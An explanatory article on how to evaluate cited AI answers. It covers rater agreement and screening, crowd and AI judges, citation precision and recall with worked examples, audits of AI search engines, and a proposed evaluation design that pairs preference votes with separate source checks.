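If answer A is clearly better, each rater might have a 90% chance of choosing it. Two raters will then agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of such pairs. If A is only slightly better, equally careful raters might each have a 60% chance of choosing it, and two of them will agree on 52% of pairs.

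*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports 55% agreement between experts who compared six report-writing systems, several of them similar in quality. Agreement was much higher when the analysis included only three clearly different systems. Low agreement may therefore mean only that the systems were close in quality.

### Crowd workers who match the researchers

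For GopherCite's main task, DeepMind recruited people in the UK who spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. To pass, they had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on each of plausibility, support and overall preference, excluding ties. Only 24 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the human votes used in training.

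A test of only 20 comparisons will pass some weaker raters and fail some good ones. With no ties, a rater needs 17 matches to reach 85%. Someone who would match the researchers' preferences 75% of the time in the long run has a 23% chance of reaching 17, and someone who would match them 90% of the time has a 13% chance of falling short. Requiring a pass on all three judgements excludes more of the weaker raters, but also more of the good ones. The first 20 comparisons also used questions people had typed into Google, so they tested judgement of short factual answers more than of explanations.

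Menick and colleagues opened the Reddit comparison to a wider pool, excluded everyone who had passed the earlier screening, and relied on the four easy examples instead. After each example, they gave the correct answer and explained it, so the check also trained the raters. In the selected pool, three people judged each pair instead of six.

About 15% of people failed the easy examples, while 76% failed the first round of the stricter screening. Many of the 76% may have been careless, but some probably understood the task and preferred different answers.

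### Contractors hired after a trial

OpenAI hired 56 contractors for WebGPT, ten through the freelance site Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. Each completed a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor.

Nakano and colleagues found that contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. When one rater chose an answer and the other called a tie, they counted it as half a match, so guessing would score slightly over 50%. If ties were uncommon, 73% agreement corresponds to a chance-corrected score of about 0.45.

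The contractors agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the researchers, which is some reassurance that they had not developed a shared standard of their own.

WebGPT's 74% isn't comparable to GopherCite's 85%. DeepMind's figure was a pass mark that excluded ties, and the answers were shorter. If one person chose a tie and the other didn't in 20% of WebGPT's shared comparisons, and nobody agreed on a tie, dropping those comparisons would raise 74% to 80%.

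OpenAI also asked its contractors in a survey what shortcuts they had found. This is an easy way to learn whether raters are skipping the evidence, although they may not admit it.

### Experts in the subject

Xu and colleagues looked for people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields and work experience in it. They paid 35 candidates to try five questions each. Thirteen met the standard and were willing to continue.

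The experts judged 140 pairs of answers, 20 in each field. In 75 pairs, a popular Reddit answer was compared with one from GPT-3, and in the other 65, a popular Reddit answer was compared with a less popular one. The experts had to choose an answer, justify the choice, and say whether the decision was difficult. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes and paid $3.25.

| Field | Experts | Fleiss' kappa |
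|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 0.65 |
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 0.50 |
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 |
| Chemistry, law, technology | 1 each | Can't be measured |

With only 20 pairs per field, small differences in kappa mean little. If each answer won about half the time, the two physicists agreed on about 15 pairs and the two economists on about 14. In three fields, the results depend entirely on one person's judgement.

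Experts agreed on 80% of pairs and WebGPT's contractors on 73%, before correcting for chance. This difference doesn't show that expertise makes raters more consistent, because the experts couldn't choose a tie and some of their pairs compared two Reddit answers. They agreed more often on those pairs than on other pairs, and WebGPT's data had no equivalent.

SciArena found similar agreement. Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher from a closely related field judge 400 of the comparisons, and the two verdicts matched 82% of the time.

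### Whether ordinary crowd workers are reliable

Experts are expensive, so it matters whether crowd workers can replace them. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, using answers of about 250 words with citations. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model writes from documents that a search has found. For each of 65 topics, people wrote three answers and GPT-4o wrote three, all from the same 20 retrieved passages.

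The researchers recruited 420 workers through the website Prolific, all with long records of approved work. Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven questions, which gives 47,320 judgements. The questions asked which answer:

- better answers the query
- is easier to follow
- has a more consistent style
- covers more aspects of the topic
- explains things in more detail
- is clearer about how different views fit together
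- is better overall

Agreement was low at first, with an average alpha of 0.19. The researchers then used software to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the weakest quarter of workers. They also separated the pairs for which most of the seven questions had no majority answer.

| Pairs | All workers | Without the weakest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,352 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 1,062 with a clearer difference | 0.27 | 0.48 |
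| 290 that were nearly equal | −0.07 | |

Three of the researchers judged 30 of the nearly equal pairs themselves and reached an alpha of only 0.03, so better raters wouldn't have fixed the low agreement on these pairs. The researchers did choose the neutral option more often than the crowd workers, who tended to pick a side.

The improvement from 0.19 to 0.48 is partly circular. The software estimates a worker's competence largely from how well their votes fit everyone else's, so removing the lowest scorers is bound to raise agreement, as is dropping pairs without a majority. But when Gienapp and colleagues applied the same filter to workers who had scored one answer at a time, alpha reached only 0.21. Although that test covered just 47 answers, it suggests that the filter alone can't produce high agreement.

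Speed is another concern. Workers took 25 minutes on average for 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair to read two answers and reply to seven questions. Many people would need two minutes for the reading alone.

Gienapp and colleagues conclude that crowd judgements are reliable if developers control for competence. However, they didn't ask workers to judge factual correctness or consistency with the sources, because that would have required comparing each answer with its sources in depth. The study therefore supports using crowd workers to judge coverage and clarity, but it didn't test whether they can tell if a citation supports its claim.

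### AI judges as substitutes

Gienapp and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge some of the same pairs. Its verdicts on overall quality were fairly consistent when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, with an alpha of 0.64 or 0.86 depending on the prompt. But its agreement with the workers' combined verdicts was only 0.06 or 0.09. It also tended to favour the same answer on all seven questions, whereas people distinguished between the questions.

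GPT-4o dates from 2024 and had written half the answers itself. AI judges often favour their own writing, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, so this may have been an unusually hard test. Other studies give a more mixed picture:

| Study | Task | People with each other | AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Arguments | 56% | 72%, against the majority vote |
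| *The Alien Space of Science* | AI-written research reports | 58% | 68%, against individual experts |
| SciArena | Scientific answers with citations | 82% | 65%, against individual researchers |

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other. This is possible because individual votes contain noise. If two experts agree 58% of the time, a judge that always picked the more popular side would match individual experts at most about 70% of the time, so the AI judge was close to the limit. However, the test used only ten pairs, and the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%.

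SciArena's test is much larger, with 2,000 votes, and closer to the task of judging cited answers. OpenAI's o3, the best model Zhao and colleagues tested, agreed with researchers 17 percentage points less often than researchers agreed with each other. Newer models may do better. The AI test left out ties, which makes the size of the gap slightly uncertain, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain it.

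Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *LLMAdBench* (2026) combined eight of them by majority vote, and the result was less accurate than one model trained on human preferences. If the judges share a bias, such as favouring long answers, they will agree with each other and all be wrong. Before using AI judges, a developer should compare them with human raters on the same kind of pairs, and measure how well the raters agree with each other to set a fair standard for the judges.

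### Whose taste the screening selects

One objection to DeepMind's screening is that if only people who share the researchers' preferences can vote, the votes may reflect little more than those preferences.

This effect can be strong. Suppose half the applicants like brief answers and half like detailed ones, and the two tastes lead to different choices on 30% of pairs. The researchers like brief answers, and everyone is careful and follows their own taste 95% of the time. Applicants who like brief answers then have a 98% chance of matching the researchers on at least 17 of 20 pairs, while those who like detailed answers have an 8% chance. As a result, 93% of the resulting pool prefers brief answers. Its members will also agree with each other very often, so a high agreement figure wouldn't reveal the skew.

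Nakano and colleagues defended their detailed instructions by arguing that untrained raters have tastes too, and that the developer doesn't know what those tastes are. A developer who publishes the criteria and selects raters who apply them at least knows what the votes measure, and others can object to the criteria.

This reply works better for some judgements than for others. Whether a quotation supports a claim has something close to a right answer, so it makes sense to exclude raters who often get it wrong. DeepMind also screened raters on overall preference, which has no such answer. It could have screened only on plausibility and support, and let the raters who passed differ in their preferences.

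Developers can also raise agreement without excluding any raters, by clarifying the instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that handle images and text, researchers revised their instructions after several pilots, and the share of comparisons without disagreement among three annotators rose from 63% to 75%. Clearer instructions can also impose the researchers' taste, for example by telling raters always to prefer the shorter answer, but anyone who reads the instructions can see that preference.

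GopherCite's Reddit comparison used a wider pool of raters, who didn't have to share the researchers' preferences. This partly guarded against measuring only those preferences, so the result was a better test of whether other people liked the answers.

### When disagreement is information

In a study by Xu and colleagues, two physicists compared answers about how a loudspeaker can play several frequencies at once. One answer used the analogy of waves colliding in the ocean. The first physicist rejected it because ocean waves and sound waves move differently, while the second preferred it because the analogy made the idea easy to understand. Xu and colleagues stress that such disagreement doesn't mean one of the experts has failed. The ocean analogy may suit a curious beginner but mislead a physics student.

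A majority vote hides disagreement among raters. If 70% of raters want a simple explanation and 30% want an exact one, the simple explanation will usually win. A reward model trained on majority votes will learn little about what the other 30% need. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent whole social groups in the same way.

But raters don't always split because their needs differ. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have no real preference and choose only because the task requires it. Treating their votes as a minority view would be a mistake.

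Developers can separate the two cases by showing raters some of the same pairs again later. Someone with no preference will often switch sides, while someone with different needs will make the same choice again. On SciArena, researchers repeated their own verdicts 94% of the time after at least two weeks, but matched another researcher only 82% of the time. Unless they remembered their earlier votes, much of the 12-point gap probably comes from lasting differences between people. The repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is much lower, at 68%, so much of the disagreement between raters there could be noise.

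If the differences are stable, the developer needs to know what explains them. Asking raters how well they know the subject and what they would use the answer for takes a few seconds per question. The developer can then report separate win rates for beginners and specialists.

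## Should support for the claims be judged separately from preference?

A rater who can't open the sources may choose the answer with the weaker evidence, and the vote won't reveal the mistake. Evaluators have to check the claims against the cited pages to find out how often this happens. The results are usually reported as citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany, and citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support.

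### Counting good and bad citations

This invented answer explains in four sentences, with five citations, why the sea is salty.

| Sentence | How much of it each cited page supports |
|---|---|
| Rain dissolves salts out of rocks, and rivers carry them to the sea. | Geology page: all |
| Vents on the sea floor add more salt, and evaporation leaves it behind. | Page on vents: first half. Page on climate: second half |
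| The Dead Sea is about ten times as salty as the ocean. | Encyclopedia: all. Hotel page: only that it is saltier |
| The sea gets noticeably saltier every century. | No citation |

The citations fully support three of the four sentences, so recall is 75%. The second sentence counts as supported because its two cited pages together support the whole sentence.

Precision is harder to calculate because three of the citations support only part of their sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, counted partial support only if the citations together supported the whole sentence and none did so alone. Under this rule, the pages on vents and climate count. The hotel page doesn't, because the encyclopedia already supports the whole sentence, so precision is four out of five, or 80%.

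Other rules give very different precision figures for the same answer, so a figure means little unless the rule is stated. If only full support counts, precision is 40%. Worledge and colleagues accepted a citation if it supported at least one claim in the sentence, which would give 100%. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a weighted version, in which assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, grade support as full, partial or none. With half a point for partial support, this answer would score 70%.

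Developers need to measure both recall and precision because it is easy to do well on just one. An answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. An answer with ten statements and a single citation, which supports one of them, would have 100% precision but only 10% recall.

Recall also depends on which statements need a source. WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge without a source. Liu and colleagues expected a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

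### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues used these measures to audit four search engines that wrote answers with citations. In February and March 2023, they sent each one 1,450 queries, including ELI5 questions, Google searches and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four crowd workers rated how fluent and how useful each answer seemed, on five-point scales, before checking its citations. Rating and checking an answer with citations took about four minutes.

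| System | Fluency | Perceived usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat seemed the most fluent and useful, but its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. People voting on the same first impressions would probably have preferred it to the other systems.

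Across the four systems, perceived usefulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this, because text copied from a page is almost always supported by that page but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer wasn't very useful. Systems whose sentences were closer to their sources also tended to have higher citation precision (correlation 0.80).

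However, a correlation based on four systems is weak evidence. It weakens to −0.78 without Bing Chat, and Perplexity did slightly better than NeevaAI on both measures. The correlation is also between whole systems, so it doesn't show that the most useful-looking answers from any one system had the worst citations.

Worledge and colleagues' later experiment suggests that the conflict is avoidable. GPT-4 chose its quotations before writing, and precision stayed between 95% and 100% even in the reworded answers that people found more useful. Recall fell, most sharply in the freest version, though for that version the researchers had told the model to add information beyond the quotations. Google's Gemini, tested in August and September 2024, had a recall of only 15%, but its answers seemed about as useful as rewritten ones that kept to what the quotations implied and had far better recall.

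*TRACE* (2026), a small study of travel recommendations, found the same kind of reversal as the 2023 audit. Five annotators rated a language model's answers as more informative and natural than those of two systems based on retrieved text, but the language model had the lowest citation precision.

### What later audits found

Most later audits use an AI judge, because people can't check tens of thousands of claims. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public systems on 303 questions. Citation accuracy ranged from 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79% for its deep research mode, which searches for longer and writes a report. These figures are approximate, because the AI judge's decisions about whether sources supported claims had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

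*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

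Their method was strict. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even those it wasn't meant to cover. The judge also considered each page separately, so in the answer about the sea, the pages on vents and climate would probably both have failed.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, on medical questions. An AI judge found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could score. Because the judge was stricter than people, the researchers corrected the figure to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation.

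*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much better results on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research system to 94% for Claude with search.

The audits differ too much in their questions, answer lengths and rules to show whether systems have improved since 2023. Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages are usually on topic but often don't support the claim, so a page's title can badly mislead a rater.

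### Can an overall vote detect weak citations?

Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, compared experts' preferences with a benchmark that scores citations separately. In this benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, an AI judge gives long reports on computer-science questions four scores:

- Answer recall, the share of necessary points that the report covers.
- Answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question.
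- Citation precision, with credit for partial support.
- Citation recall.

The overall score is the average of the four.

The researchers hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. For each of 200 questions, two experts each read the same reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preference, with ties allowed. Each ranking gives three pairwise comparisons, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs, each judged by two experts. A ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, so the work took at least 300 hours in total.

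The experts agreed on 55% of pairs, if a pair counts as a disagreement when only one of them called a tie. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit for those pairs raises agreement to 82.9%, but even if every disagreement involved a tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The 82.9% figure would make sense if they gave full credit. In that case, the experts chose opposite winners on only about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether either report was better.

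Preferences matched the benchmark better for whole systems than for single reports. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for reports. On pairs where the experts agreed, it was 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for reports. Systems may match better because averaging over many questions cancels some of the quirks of individual judgements.

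Much of the disagreement between the experts and the benchmark was over Elicit, which the experts ranked fifth and the benchmark ranked second. Without Elicit, their agreement on systems rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where experts agreed with each other. The 1.00 is limited evidence because five systems make only ten pairs. The researchers had put all the reports into one format, and they suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse than its makers intended.

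The experts' votes were a poor guide to citation quality. The benchmark's citation precision scores agreed with the experts' preferences on 42.3% of pairs, counting shared ties as agreement, and its citation recall scores agreed on 41.9%. Its overall score agreed more often, on 51.6% of pairs, which is close to the experts' agreement with each other.

### Judging each quality directly

In a second task, experts judged the four qualities themselves. They marked irrelevant passages, rated how fully each report covered what they expected, and checked the evidence for five to eight central claims. Then they ranked the three reports as before. Each set of three took 90 minutes, about twice as long as ranking alone.

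Hwang and colleagues ran this task with two levels of expertise. Four "near-experts" judged 60 pairs of answers to benchmark questions in or near their field. All five people then acted as "deep experts" by writing questions on subjects they knew intimately and judging 75 pairs of answers. The table shows how often the benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' overall preferences and their direct judgements of the same quality.

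| Benchmark score | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same quality | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

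Direct questions more than doubled agreement on answer recall but barely changed it on citation precision. One likely reason for the small change in citation precision is that the experts chose which claims to check, and often chose different ones from the AI judge.

To remove this problem, the researchers had 15 specialists in AI and language processing check 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. The specialists agreed with the judge 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim and 69% of the time on whether the claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge had accepted a claim that the specialist rejected.

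Overall, the AI judge seems closer to a near-expert than to a deep expert. Hwang and colleagues think deep experts have more specific expectations, for example about how much evidence a claim needs. But with 60 pairs in one test and 75 in the other, an eight-point gap could easily be chance. The two tests also used different questions, and another system replaced Elicit in the deep-expert test.

On relevance, by contrast, deep experts agreed with the judge more than near-experts did. The researchers showed experts 151 of their disagreements with the judge about relevance, along with the judge's reasons where available. Both groups insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts more often switched to the judge's verdict, while deep experts more often said that either view was reasonable.

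Hwang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Use overall preferences to check a benchmark's ranking of systems. To check its score for a particular quality, ask people about that quality, with instructions that mirror the AI judge's.
- Report agreement together with its context, including results for each quality, who the annotators were, which systems they compared and where they disagreed.
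- Match the annotators to the purpose. Deep experts, ideally judging answers to their own questions, suit qualities that need detailed knowledge. Near-experts may be better for checking an AI judge that is supposed to represent general users.

### The case for one vote

A single vote costs about half as much as the full set of judgements in Hwang and colleagues' study. It also reflects qualities that nobody thought to list. Their experts separately rated qualities such as organisation and flow, which the benchmark does not measure, and these also seemed to affect preferences, more for some people than for others.

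A checklist also requires someone to decide how much each item matters, whereas in an overall vote each rater decides that for themselves. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and completeness most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. The benchmark gives all four scores equal weight, which probably matches neither expert's priorities.

### The case for separate checks

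When raters cast a single vote for the better answer, good writing can make up for bad evidence. Judging support separately prevents this, because a developer can then require a minimum level of support however much people like the answer. It also helps the developer decide whether to work on a system's prose or its citations, which isn't clear from knowing only that the system lost 55% of its comparisons.

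The two judgements also need different conditions. Preference should come from someone who reads roughly as a user would. Checking citations takes time and close attention to the cited pages, and someone who has just spent an hour finding faults in a report's evidence no longer reads like a typical user. If one person does both jobs, their opinion of the answer can also affect how they judge its facts, as Hosking and colleagues saw with irrelevant texts.

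Another option is to check reports before the vote. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, people and an AI checker removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganised citations before experts compared the rest. This stops a clearly faulty report from winning. However, the researchers used the votes to train a model that writes marking criteria for each question, rewarding it when its criteria favoured the report that people had preferred. Because the votes contain few examples of the faults that the check removed, they can teach such a model little about them.

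Separate checks of support also leave gaps. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### Using the extra judgements in training

OpenAI and DeepMind trained their reward models differently. The reward model for OpenAI's WebGPT learned only from the final rating. Nakano and colleagues also tried training it to predict some of the raters' other marks, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

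That result casts doubt on whether the extra marking was worth the effort, but the marks may still have been useful. Accuracy here meant predicting which answer raters preferred. If raters sometimes preferred a poorly supported answer, a reward model trained to detect weak support could choose better answers without predicting raters' votes any more accurately. Raters could also skip the marking in most comparisons, which left less data to train on.

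Menick and colleagues did include a separate judgement for GopherCite. Their reward model predicted which answer raters preferred and whether each answer was both plausible and supported. Its training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, was the average of the two:

loss = (preference loss + plausible-and-supported loss) / 2

Each part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance to the answer that raters preferred, so the preference loss is 0.22. If raters marked an answer as unsupported but the model gave it a 90% chance of being plausible and supported, the second loss is 2.30 and the average is 1.26. If the model had given that answer a 10% chance, the average would be 0.16. The model therefore has to learn to detect weak support even when it already predicts the vote correctly.

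GopherCite's votes also reflected support, because when only one answer passed both tests, raters had to prefer it. The extra term is likely to matter more when raters vote freely, because a well-written answer with weak evidence can then win.

### A design that uses both

Suppose a developer has 800 questions and is deciding whether to replace system A with system B. For each question, one rater sees both answers with page titles and quoted passages, but doesn't open the pages. The rater chooses A, B, "both good", "both bad" or "unsure".

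Before the voting starts, the developer picks 200 of the questions at random for a source check. People other than the voters check one answer at a time, without knowing which system wrote it or how anyone voted. At the four minutes per answer that Liu and colleagues' workers needed, checking 400 answers, two per question, takes about 27 hours. Long reports would take much longer.

TREC's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs*, written for medical answers, provide a good procedure. The checker first decides whether the answer addresses the question, and stops if it doesn't. Next, they split each sentence into single facts and look for relevant sentences in each cited document. For each fact, they then label the document as supporting, contradicting, on topic but inconclusive, or irrelevant.

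Checkers won't be able to open every page. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026) leaves out claims whose pages can't be reached and reports their share separately, so that a system isn't penalised because a site blocks access. But if checkers find that a page never existed, they should count the citation as failed. Otherwise a system could avoid penalties by inventing addresses.

In this design, an answer passes if it addresses the question, its citations fully support every central claim, and no cited page contradicts it. Judging whole answers in this way also stops long ones from dominating the result. These are invented results for the 200 checked questions, with "both good", "both bad" and "unsure" counted as ties:

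| Result of the source check | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 14 | 46 | 100 |
| Only A passes | 20 | 6 | 24 | 50 |
| Only B passes | 6 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Both fail | 12 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 26 | 96 | 200 |

B wins the vote with 54.5%, but only 60% of its answers pass, compared with 75% of A's. If a passing answer automatically beat a failing one, B's win rate would fall to 44.5%. The rule determines which system comes first, so the developer should choose it before seeing any results.

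A reasonable rule is that B replaces A only if it wins the vote across all 800 questions and the source check rules out a pass rate more than five points below A's. Here B's pass rate is 15 points lower, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 23, so the developer keeps A. If the interval had run from 2 to 12 points, the developer would need to check more answers before deciding. The five-point limit is a judgement about how much support is worth giving up for an answer that people like better. It should be lower for medical advice and could be higher for cooking ideas.

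The developer should publish the win rate and the pass rates separately, even though the rule combines them. A single figure of 44.5% would hide that people liked B's answers more. The best next step may be to improve B's citations without changing how it writes.

Training needs its own rule for cases where the preference vote and the support check conflict. In 30 of the checked pairs, the rater preferred an answer that failed the check over one that passed. Reversing those votes would train the reward model on preferences that the raters didn't have. It would be better to keep the votes as they are and train a second model to predict whether an answer will pass the check. The system could then discard drafts that are likely to fail and use the reward model to choose among the rest.

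Four hundred checked answers are probably too few to train that second model well, so the developer may want an AI judge to label more. Comparing the judge's labels with the human checks can show how far to trust it. The judge in Hwang and colleagues' study was usually too lenient. The one in *InsightRAG* (2026) disagreed with people on four of 24 citations and was too lenient each time. The judge of Google's medical answers was too strict.

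If *q* is the share of answers that the judge passes, the usual correction is

true pass rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *s* is the share of good answers that the judge passes and *f* is the share of bad answers that it passes by mistake. Suppose the judge passes 70% of B's answers overall. On the answers that people checked, it passed 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 62%. The developer should estimate *s* and *f* separately for each system, because a judge may be more easily taken in by one system's style than by the other's.
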